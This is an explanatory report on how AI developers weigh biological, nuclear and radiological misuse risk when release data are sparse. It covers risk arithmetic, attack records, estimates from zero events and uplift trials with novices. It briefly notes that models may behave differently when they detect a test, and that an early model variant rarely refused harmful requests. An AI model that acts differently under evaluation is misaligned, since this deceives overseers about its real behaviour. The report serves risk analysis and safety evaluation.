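# Deciding on AI releases when the data on biological and nuclear misuse are sparse

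## The release decision and why its data are imprecise

Before a company releases a new AI model, it has to judge whether the model could help someone kill large numbers of people. This applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the ability that helps a student with a biology paper could also help someone make a weapon. Biological and nuclear weapons get particular attention because of the harm they could do, but they are also the threats with the least data. According to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, no one has yet carried out a biological attack with AI help, and companies and governments have to decide while experts still disagree about how much to worry.

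A developer with a finished model has roughly four options. It can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access with safeguards that reduce misuse, such as refusals, filters, user vetting and monitoring. It can limit access to vetted users. Or it can hold the model back. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats these as points on a gradient, and companies do combine them. For example, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public "for now" while giving restricted access.

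The options differ most in whether the developer can reverse its decision. A company that hosts a model can later add a filter or close an account. Once the weights are public, it can do neither, and others can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards, as the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Holding a model back also carries risk. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, and staff often use the most advanced systems before anyone outside does.

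The company developing an AI model usually decides whether to release it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft maker, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers write their own criteria, although European guidance requires them to give reasons for going ahead. The Centre for Future Generations found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release model weights.

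The benefits and harms of a release also fall on different people. The developer earns revenue, and users benefit too. For open-weight models, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* lists startups, educators, governments and independent researchers who could not otherwise study or afford such systems. The victims of an attack might never have used the model, and might live in a country whose government had no say in its release. Delaying a release also harms people if it holds up medical research, but those people are even harder to count.

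### Risk, and what one model adds to it

Safety engineers define risk by two quantities, the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for product safety. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack with a million deaths has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year:

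0.001 per year × 1,000,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths per year

It would be a mistake to consider only the most likely outcome, which is no attack, because that ignores the expected loss, meaning the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. Small errors in small probabilities also matter, because the expected loss doubles if the true chance is 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

Some of the 1,000 expected deaths are not due to AI, since the attack might happen without it. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to what already exists, including the risk from other developers' models. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack from 0.10% to 0.12%, its marginal risk would be 200 expected deaths a year. Absolute risk is the total, here 1,200 expected deaths a year. A decision based on marginal risk can be the opposite of one based on absolute risk. If five developers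 have equivalent models, any one of which would raise the chance to 0.12%, the first to release adds 200 expected deaths a year and each of the others adds almost none. If every developer expects its rivals to release anyway, all five can call their own contribution negligible, even though their releases together add 200 expected deaths a year.

Marginal risk remains a useful measure because withholding a model achieves little if everybody already has the capabilities it offers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for open models that only replicate cheap and accessible capabilities, but adds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

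Such a comparison measures uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with other available tools, such as internet search. A high score on a biology test is therefore not evidence of uplift by itself, because a person with a search engine might do as well. Uplift also does not translate directly into risk, because a more capable person still needs a motive, materials and time.

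Because the full multiplication is so difficult, most developers instead set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said a model needs stronger safeguards, and test whether a new model has reached it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists such thresholds among the elements common to twelve companies' policies. A threshold typically describes what a model could do and for whom. Developers usually do not state the probability that somebody will then attack, so outsiders cannot inspect the judgement about risk behind the choice of threshold.

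### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about a future attack has two parts, which call for different responses. The first is chance variation, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. A player who knows that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six still cannot predict the next throw. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. If somebody may have weighted the die, the player also does not know the chance of a six.

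The example above shows both. If the yearly chance of an attack were exactly 0.1%, a decade would pass without one about 99% of the time (0.999¹⁰), so an attack-free decade would not be a sign that the estimate was too high. But nobody knows that the chance is 0.1%. An analyst might only be able to defend a range from 0.01% to 1%, which puts the expected loss between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year. A probability given as a range because the evidence does not support a single number is called an imprecise probability.

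More research can narrow the range, but only changes in the world, such as better safeguards or better defences against disease, can affect the chance variation. A developer who delays a release to learn more should therefore be able to name a study that could plausibly move the range far enough to change the decision.

### Where the imprecision comes from

The most obvious source of imprecision is the small number of past events. Analysts can count cases of fraud and cyberattacks, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports many cases and rapid growth in both, using the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. For biology, it cites a warning from an international group of experts. Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026) reports another warning, from Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service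 MI5, who said in October 2026 that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons, including in the hands of non-state groups. Warnings from well-informed people are evidence, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), by a committee of American experts, explains that analysts usually deal with sparse data by combining what they have with expert opinion, models and figures from similar situations. Their answer then depends partly on which situations they regard as similar.

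Attackers also adapt, so a rate observed under old defences may not hold under new ones. An engineer can use a century of river levels to plan a dyke because the river does not respond to the dyke, but a terrorist group that finds one route closed may try another or give up. The National Academies committee therefore wants the probability of each event to depend on the earlier decisions of both sides. The division of labour in the US government makes this hard. The committee heard that intelligence agencies, for long-standing reasons of oversight, do not analyse how adversaries interact with American plans and choices. AI developers face the same difficulty, because a user refused by one model can turn to another. A developer may know how many requests it blocked but not how many attempts it prevented.

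Secrecy hides some of the existing evidence. The committee gathered its information in classified meetings over seven months and published an abbreviated report. Secrecy and divided responsibilities can also isolate analysts from one another. According to the committee, other agencies did not know of or dismissed two government capabilities for analysing nuclear risk, one for terrorism and one for war. Companies also have reasons to withhold details, since a full account of a dangerous test result could itself be dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting at which experts suggested publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. That would help people with access to those channels, but everyone else would still have to take the conclusions on trust.

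Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make and use a weapon, so they rely on proxies such as examination questions, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks. Every proxy needs an assumption about how it relates to the real act, and that assumption is often less well supported than the measurement. If a model's score on a set of laboratory questions rises from 40% to 60%, no accepted formula converts the gain into a probability of attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side, on which most evaluations concentrate. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes as a growing problem. Proxies can therefore overstate or understate the risk. Participants at the 2025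 meeting cautioned policymakers against assuming either that impressive answers mean real-world capability or that today's obstacles will last.

Finally, models change faster than researchers publish. One participant at that meeting observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had used models created in 2022. Testing before release is quicker but gives testers little time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers received access to one of OpenAI's models on 26 October 2026 and delivered their final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The model changed even during those three weeks. An early variant, with OpenAI's external filters off, rarely refused one set of harmful requests. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. The testing clearly did some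 good, but the change also shows that a result holds only for the version and safeguards tested.

### Biological, nuclear and radiological misuse

How much any of this matters depends on the threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what means, by which steps and with what result. (Here the AI system is a possible source of the threat, whereas in cybersecurity, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the term refers to threats against a computer system.) A threat model identifies which obstacle actually stops an attacker, and AI help matters most when it makes that obstacle easier to overcome.

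In biology the main obstacle is laboratory skill, much of which is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and hard to write down. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that a list of instructions is unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon, and that moving from design to physical testing is a significant bottleneck. AI's usefulness therefore depends on the stage of the work and what the person can already do. But tacit knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Homeland Security News Wire reports that SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. If bad advice was part of the obstacle, better models could remove that part even if the novices' hands-on skills did not improve.

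Some biological agents also spread from person to person, and their effects may take days or weeks to appear. An attack can therefore harm far more people than were first exposed, and the possible harm extends to very high levels. A small increase in the number of people capable of such an attack could matter a great deal.

The main barrier to making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the right material. A group without it cannot make a nuclear explosion, however well it understands the physics, and no AI model can supply it. The National Academies committee found that analysts of nuclear terrorism therefore focus on how available the material is and how well it is secured. For most would-be attackers, AI help with knowledge leaves that barrier in place. Such help would matter more to a group that had already obtained material, and the chance of that happening depends mostly on guards, inventories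 and border controls.

A radiological device disperses radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Suitable material is in wider civilian use than the material for a nuclear bomb, so it is easier to obtain, but the likely death toll is far smaller, and much of the damage would be contamination, cost and fear. Even substantial uplift from AI would add few expected deaths compared with the biological case. A single verdict on "weapons of mass destruction" would obscure these differences between biological, nuclear and radiological risks.

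### Words and numbers

Analysts can express all these judgements in words, scores or probabilities. In a qualitative assessment, they might call an attack unlikely and its impact high. In a quantitative one, they give a probability for each level of harm. Semi-quantitative methods, such as points on a scale, lie between the two. The US government uses both qualitative and quantitative methods. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, has a qualitative tool for assessing the risk that deterrence fails, while the Department of Homeland Security calculates probabilities and consequences for a set of terrorism scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can create a false sense of precision, which is a serious objection when the inputs are guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that numbers make it easier to find out where people disagree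 and to learn from errors. Words can hide large disagreements. Two experts may both call an attack that would kill a million people "unlikely" when one means a yearly chance of 1 in 20, or 50,000 expected deaths a year, and the other means 1 in 10,000, or 100 expected deaths a year.

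## What the record of past attacks can support

The usual way to estimate how often something happens is to count past cases. Non-state groups have carried out very few biological or nuclear attacks, and those few do not resemble each other much.

### The main cases

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee movement, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated salad bars in a nearby town with salmonella. They hoped to keep voters away from a local election. About 750 people fell ill, and nobody died.

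Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far greater ambitions. It released anthrax near Tokyo in June 1993 and harmed nobody. *Rare Events* (2009), by JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, attributes the failure to the cult mistakenly using a harmless vaccine strain. The cult also tried to obtain the Ebola virus. In 1995 it released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people by JASON's count, or 14 by Transformer's.

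Transformer reports that the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people, while JASON gives seven. JASON attributed the letters to a US government employee and therefore doubted whether they were bioterrorism. With so few cases, leaving one out changes the rate considerably. The case is also an imperfect guide to AI risk, because a trained insider needs a chatbot's help less than a cult does.

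No non-state group has detonated a nuclear weapon, but the National Academies committee lists Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda among those that sought one. Al-Qaeda got as far as testing conventional explosives. Thieves have taken highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and insiders did it or helped in every case where investigators know how it happened. But the committee notes that sellers with weapons-usable material are still rare, and so are real buyers. Police can learn how drug markets work from thousands of sales, but they have no comparable record of nuclear material sales.

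### What the databases count

The most detailed public list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents involving non-state actors comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. START first called it POICN, short for Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes the current version, which has 593 events up to 2024.

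Fewer than half of the recorded incidents, 284, were attacks or attempted attacks. The others were mostly plots and attempts to acquire material. Only 28 of the 284 involved a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological case has involved a toxin, a poison made by a living thing that cannot spread from person to person. The 284 caused 546 known deaths over 35 years, presumably mostly from chemicals, which were involved in more than four fifths of the attacks.

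The list has large gaps. It starts in 1990, so it leaves out the Rajneeshees' attack. START uses only public sources, and news of an incident can take years to come out. For 28 of the attacks, nobody outside government can say how many people died. Reporting also varies by country. Of the 24 events Chinese authorities reported for the whole period, 22 took place in 1998 and involved a single group. It seems unlikely that nearly all of China's incidents happened in one year.

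START also limits the main list to people with an ideological motive, and only recently began a separate database for criminals. Binder finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to criminals with inside access, so a rate taken from the ideological list leaves out the most capable people. Breiger et al. (2016), writing about POICN and similar data, quote a warning that analysts who fill such gaps with different assumptions will reach different conclusions, and that policymakers need to know this.

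For nuclear and radioactive material, the main source is the Incident and Trafficking Database, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs with 145 participating states. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), the database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which material was outside regulatory control. The agency considers 359 of them, nearly 8%, likely to have involved trafficking or malicious use. It could not determine the intent behind another 24%, so the number of such cases could be several times higher.

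A rise in the number of incidents reported to the IAEA does not necessarily mean that the world has become more dangerous. The total rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to states reporting old incidents late (American Nuclear Society, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). Only 34 states reported anything that year. The database also cannot include thefts that nobody has noticed, which would worry a security service most.

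### Estimating a rate from zero events

No non-state group has detonated a nuclear weapon in about 80 years, but that does not mean the risk is zero. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a yearly probability from such a record. With the simplest, they assume that the probability of an attack, *p*, is the same every year and that one year has no influence on the next. The chance of 80 years without an attack is then (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

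A cautious analyst might ask how high *p* could be before this record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the answer is a 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7% per year

The figure of 3.7% a year is an upper bound on the risk, not a best guess. If the risk had been higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing as few attacks as there were.

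To get a best guess, the analyst also needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value of *p* was before anyone looked at the record. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. For *s* attacks in *n* years, the average estimate is then

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) / (80 + 2) ≈ 1.2% per year

Harold Jeffreys, a British statistician, proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and near 100%, which gives

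(*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1) = (0 + 0.5) / (80 + 1) ≈ 0.6% per year

The prior matters so much because the record contains no attacks. Using Laplace's rule is like adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without, and Jeffreys's version adds half of each. With no real attacks, the numerator consists entirely of the imaginary part, so Jeffreys's estimate is roughly half of Laplace's. If there had been 20 years with attacks, the choice would hardly matter, because the two estimates would be 25.6% and 25.3%.

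An analyst could go further and add only a tenth of an attack year and nine tenths of a quiet one, which gives a yearly risk of about 0.12%. A reasonable argument for this is that Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors both put the average yearly risk at 50% before any data, and nobody in 1945 believed that terrorists had an even chance of exploding a nuclear bomb in the following year.

The same 80 years can therefore support an annual probability of 0.12%, 0.6% or 1.2%, with a ceiling of 3.7%. For a bomb that would kill 100,000 people, that is about 120 to 3,700 expected deaths a year. To narrow the range, an analyst has to add other information, such as how hard each step of an attack would be, which pathway models are meant to incorporate.

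### How little a quiet period proves

The four years without an AI-assisted biological attack since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are very weak evidence that the danger of such attacks is exaggerated, though people sometimes cite them to argue this.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% without advanced AI help and at about 1% with it, if developers take no further precautions. Both figures are uncertain (his range for the lower one is 0.02% to 1.4%), but they are useful for seeing how much four quiet years could tell us:

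- If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of four quiet years is 0.99⁴ ≈ 96%.
- If the risk is 0.15% a year, the chance is 0.9985⁴ ≈ 99.4%.

Dividing the second chance by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which measures how far the evidence favours the lower risk. Someone who thought the two figures equally plausible in 2022 should now give the lower one a probability of about 51%. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 350 years without an attack.

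An attack would change the odds much more than a year without one. A year with an attack is almost seven times as likely if the annual risk is 1% as if it is 0.15%, so someone who began by considering the two figures equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 87%. A developer who waits for the record to settle the matter would therefore, in practice, have to wait until an attack happens.

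### How large an attack could be

The record is an even poorer guide to severity. Suppose 28 biological attacks had killed five people each. If the 29th killed a million, the average would jump from five deaths per attack to about 34,000, and nobody could have predicted this from the first 28.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large events are rare but still common enough to account for much of the total. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) found this pattern in 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks with at least ten deaths, the data fit a power law, in which the frequency of attacks with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−α). They estimated α at about 2.4. At that value, for example, attacks with at least 100 deaths are about 25 times rarer than attacks with at least ten. Under a bell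 curve, attacks ten times as deadly would almost never happen.

They then tested whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack, was a statistical outlier. They removed it from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample, and calculated how often at least one attack of that size would occur. The chance over the whole period was between 11% and 35%, depending on the type of curve, so the attack was not an outlier. But the estimates differed by a factor of three between curves that fit the known attacks about equally well, and the 90% confidence interval for one curve ran from 18% to 67%.

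A power law has no finite average if α is 2 or less, because larger and larger events keep pulling the average up. For international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard estimated α at 1.93. The world's population limits how many people an attack can kill, so the true average is finite, but it depends on the largest attack the analyst considers possible. With α at 1.93, the average is about 12 deaths per attack if the worst possible attack kills 10,000 people, and about 52 if it could kill all eight billion. The analyst cannot determine which limit to use from data on past attacks. The same problem affects any estimate of expected deaths from an engineered disease.

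Clauset and Woodard add that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size, and that in the historical data this rarity outweighs the heavy tail of their size distribution. The data include no nuclear terrorism. JASON made a similar calculation and warned that a curve fitted to past attacks gives no insight into a kind of attack that has never occurred, so analysts who extend it may greatly underestimate the risk.

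### Which cases to count, and from when

To calculate a rate, an analyst also has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases to count. This choice can matter more than the statistics. START's list has 28 biological attacks and attempts in 35 years, or 0.8 a year. An analyst who leaves out toxins, because only a living agent can cause an epidemic, finds none since 2011. One who counts only attacks that killed thousands finds none in the whole period and has to return to the formulas for zero events.

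A narrow class of past attacks resembles the feared attack more closely but contains few or no cases, while a broad class contains many cases that may not be very relevant to it. In JASON's example, a European who had seen only white swans could have used Laplace's rule to calculate a small chance that the next one would be black. But anyone who knew how strange Australian animals are would have hesitated to apply that result in Australia, where the swans are black. Attacks by novices with AI help could differ similarly from earlier attacks.

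The estimate also depends on the starting date. The eighty years without a terrorist nuclear bomb include decades in which few groups were interested in one. If the count starts in 1990, Laplace's rule gives about 2.7% a year instead of 1.2%. The shorter record is probably more relevant, but its estimate is higher only because it contains fewer years without an attack.

The rate of events has also changed over time. Binder reports that ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000, and that no year after 2017 has had more than ten. Apart from the Chinese reports of 1998, the peaks came from three organisations: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. An average over all 35 years is too low for the peaks and too high for the lulls. The next peak might depend on whether another such organisation appears, and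 the data contain only these three examples.

Clauset and Woodard's forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of attacks. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, they put the chance of another attack as deadly as the one on New York at 4–12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, at 19–46% with 2,000, and at 64–94% with 10,000. JASON, using an earlier version of the analysis and about 240 attacks a year, had estimated 7%.

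The assumption that years are independent is also doubtful. A published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), points to research in which attacks come in clusters, with each attack temporarily raising the chance of more. The reply also shows how a forecast based only on the past record can fail. In 1864 no US president had been assassinated, so such a forecast would have predicted no assassinations in the next 40 years, but assassins killed three presidents in that time, the first in 1865.

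### What JASON concluded

The US Department of Defense asked JASON whether scientific models could anticipate terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. JASON answered that nobody had documented a credible way to do it. Its main argument was that scientists learn to trust a model by comparing its predictions with what happens, which they cannot do for an event that has never happened. JASON concluded that such models "cannot be relied upon". It also called it misguided to relax the usual standards and put models into service quickly, as some people had urged because they considered the threat urgent.

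JASON allowed for some numerical estimates. It distinguished predicting a particular attack from estimating the chance of one over a long period, as seismologists do for earthquakes. Nobody can say when the next large earthquake will strike a city, but small earthquakes are common enough to show how frequency falls with size, and engineers write building codes on that basis. JASON also pointed out the limits of the comparison. Seismologists have maps of faults and some understanding of the physics, but there is no equivalent for terrorists, who react to the defences they meet.

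JASON advised analysts to collect data on hoaxes, threats, purchases of restricted materials and failed attempts, and to test whether these correlate with small attacks and whether small attacks correlate with larger ones. Sixteen years later, Binder suggested that analysts may learn more about what terrorists can do from abandoned and failed plots than from successful attacks. AI developers hold some data of this kind in the form of requests that their models refused.

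JASON's standard is hard to apply to a release decision because a developer has to decide even if nobody has validated a model of the risk, and deciding without a model still involves a guess about the probability. The report does imply that nobody should treat a single figure for the chance of a catastrophic attack as a measurement.

### Why there have been so few attacks

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what the sparse record means. Some take it as a sign that very few people want to carry out such attacks, or that the attacks are so difficult that better information would make little difference. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that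 having the skills to use a bioweapon does not necessarily mean wanting to use one.

Sceptics can also point to earlier alarms. Mueller (2012) cites a magazine survey in which 70% of prominent American foreign policy experts thought another attack on the scale of 11 September was likely in the United States by the end of 2011. None occurred. This is a good reason to be cautious about expert opinion, although one period without such an attack is weak evidence about the true risk.

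Others think attacks have been rare because the people who want to carry them out lack the skills. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that AI could give those skills to malicious but otherwise average people. If he is right, the past rate depended on a barrier that is now getting lower, and attacks could quickly become more common.

The record of past attacks cannot show how much AI would raise the risk of a catastrophic biological attack. Suppose that ten people a year would attempt one if they could, and that one in a thousand of them is able to. That gives an average of one attack every 100 years. The average would be the same if one such person appeared every 50 years and half of them were able to attack, so the record would look the same too. But if AI gave all of these people the ability, there would be ten attacks a year in the first case and one every 50 years in the second.

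The record gives some support both to the view that a lack of skill has prevented attacks and to the view that few people want to carry them out. Aum Shinrikyo had money, time and a wish to kill, but its biological programme failed, which suggests that skill was a barrier. Binder also finds that violent non-state groups generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. But many thousands of people have such skills, and hardly any have used them to attack anyone. It is also unclear how many violent people would choose a disease over a gun or a bomb, which are easier to use and more predictable. Binder recommends more research on how terrorists choose their weapons. For AI risk, this may be the most useful thing to learn from past cases, because it could help estimate how many people would attempt an attack if the skills were easier to get.

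## Experiments on whether AI helps people

Past attacks are too few to show how much a lack of skill has limited their number, but experiments can address part of that question. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group access to an AI model and another group only existing tools, set both the same task, and compare the results. This can show whether a model makes the work easier for people who attempt an attack, but not how many people want to attempt one.

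The term "uplift" is slightly misleading because it presumes an improvement, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as its main term for that reason. AI can also make people worse at a task, for example by confidently giving them wrong advice.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first choose participants who resemble the attacker in their threat model. Most trials have used novices. The researchers then randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, so that talent, patience and earlier experience are likely to be similar in both groups. If participants could choose their own group, those who chose AI might also be keener or better at finding information.

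The control group usually gets internet access, which Anthropic considers the most easily accessible alternative to AI. In a 2023 classroom exercise with no control group, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, object that nobody checked how far the students would have got with a search engine.

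The task should be moderately difficult. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, AI can barely raise the success rate, and if hardly anyone in either group succeeds, there are too few successes to compare.

Graders should not know which group a piece of work came from, since they might mark AI-assisted work more generously or more harshly. Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and this could affect how hard they try. Careful researchers register their main outcome before they see the data, because otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report the most striking one.

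Finally, the researchers must judge whether chance could explain the difference between the groups. They usually calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect, and by convention call the difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. This rule limits false alarms, but a trial can still miss a real effect. A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet and 20% with AI. A trial with 75 people in each group would miss this doubling about half the time.

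### The first planning studies

In 2024, RAND published one of the first studies to include an internet control group. It asked 45 people with varied expertise to plan a biological attack in teams, and the teams with a chatbot did not score significantly higher than those without. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, give the p-value as 0.64, so a difference at least as large as RAND's would arise about two times in three even if the chatbot had no effect. But RAND compared only 15 teams, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

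OpenAI's early-warning study, also from 2024, was larger. It involved 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates, and compared access to GPT-4 and the internet with access to the internet alone. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift either, and noted that such studies do not test whether anyone could physically build a weapon.

Anthropic has since run planning trials with groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some of them could use a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers, credited only Anthropic with such a trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable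 uplift and contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Trials of this size can therefore influence a release, though they are much too small for a precise estimate.

### Novices in the laboratory

None of these studies tested whether people could do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial to test this. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025.

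The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training but no lessons in laboratory technique, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

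An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All 153 people received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Together they represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants did them as separate exercises. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups so that the staff assessing them could not tell who had used AI.

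The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The p-value was 0.76, so there was no sign that AI helped people finish.

Some results suggested that AI helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. But leaving out the others weakens the benefit of random assignment, because people may drop out for reasons connected with their group. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided four of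 the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that they put a 95% probability on the true ratio lying in that range. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis and added it because so few people had completed the tasks. It therefore deserves less weight than a registered outcome.

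The participants' conversations with the models suggest why AI did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI asked for their materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

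### Too few successes

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside forecasters also expected much higher success rates than the trial produced. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

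The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so doubling them would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12.3%. The trial would miss such an increase almost two times in three, so it cannot exclude one. By the standard formula, the researchers would have needed about 450 people in each group, six times as many as they had, for a 90% chance of detecting it.

For the core tasks, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. At those limits, AI would reduce the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raise it to about 17%. A developer who would release a model that made success 1.2 times as likely, but not one that made it twice as likely, could not decide based on this result, because both values lie well inside the interval.

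Nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. That split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds of completing them. Someone who considered the two equally plausible beforehand should now give "no difference" a probability of about 70%. However, the data on individual steps point towards some benefit. On balance, mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, and a very large effect on this kind of work is unlikely. A small effect could still matter if many people were attempting an attack and were close to succeeding, but a trial with volunteers cannot measure how many such people there are.

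The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and the researchers simplified some of the work. A novice attempting a real attack would face more obstacles, and AI might help with only some of them.

The trial may also have understated what AI can do. Luca Righetti, one of its authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out why an experiment failed. Other people may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Righetti adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory.

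### A task that was too easy

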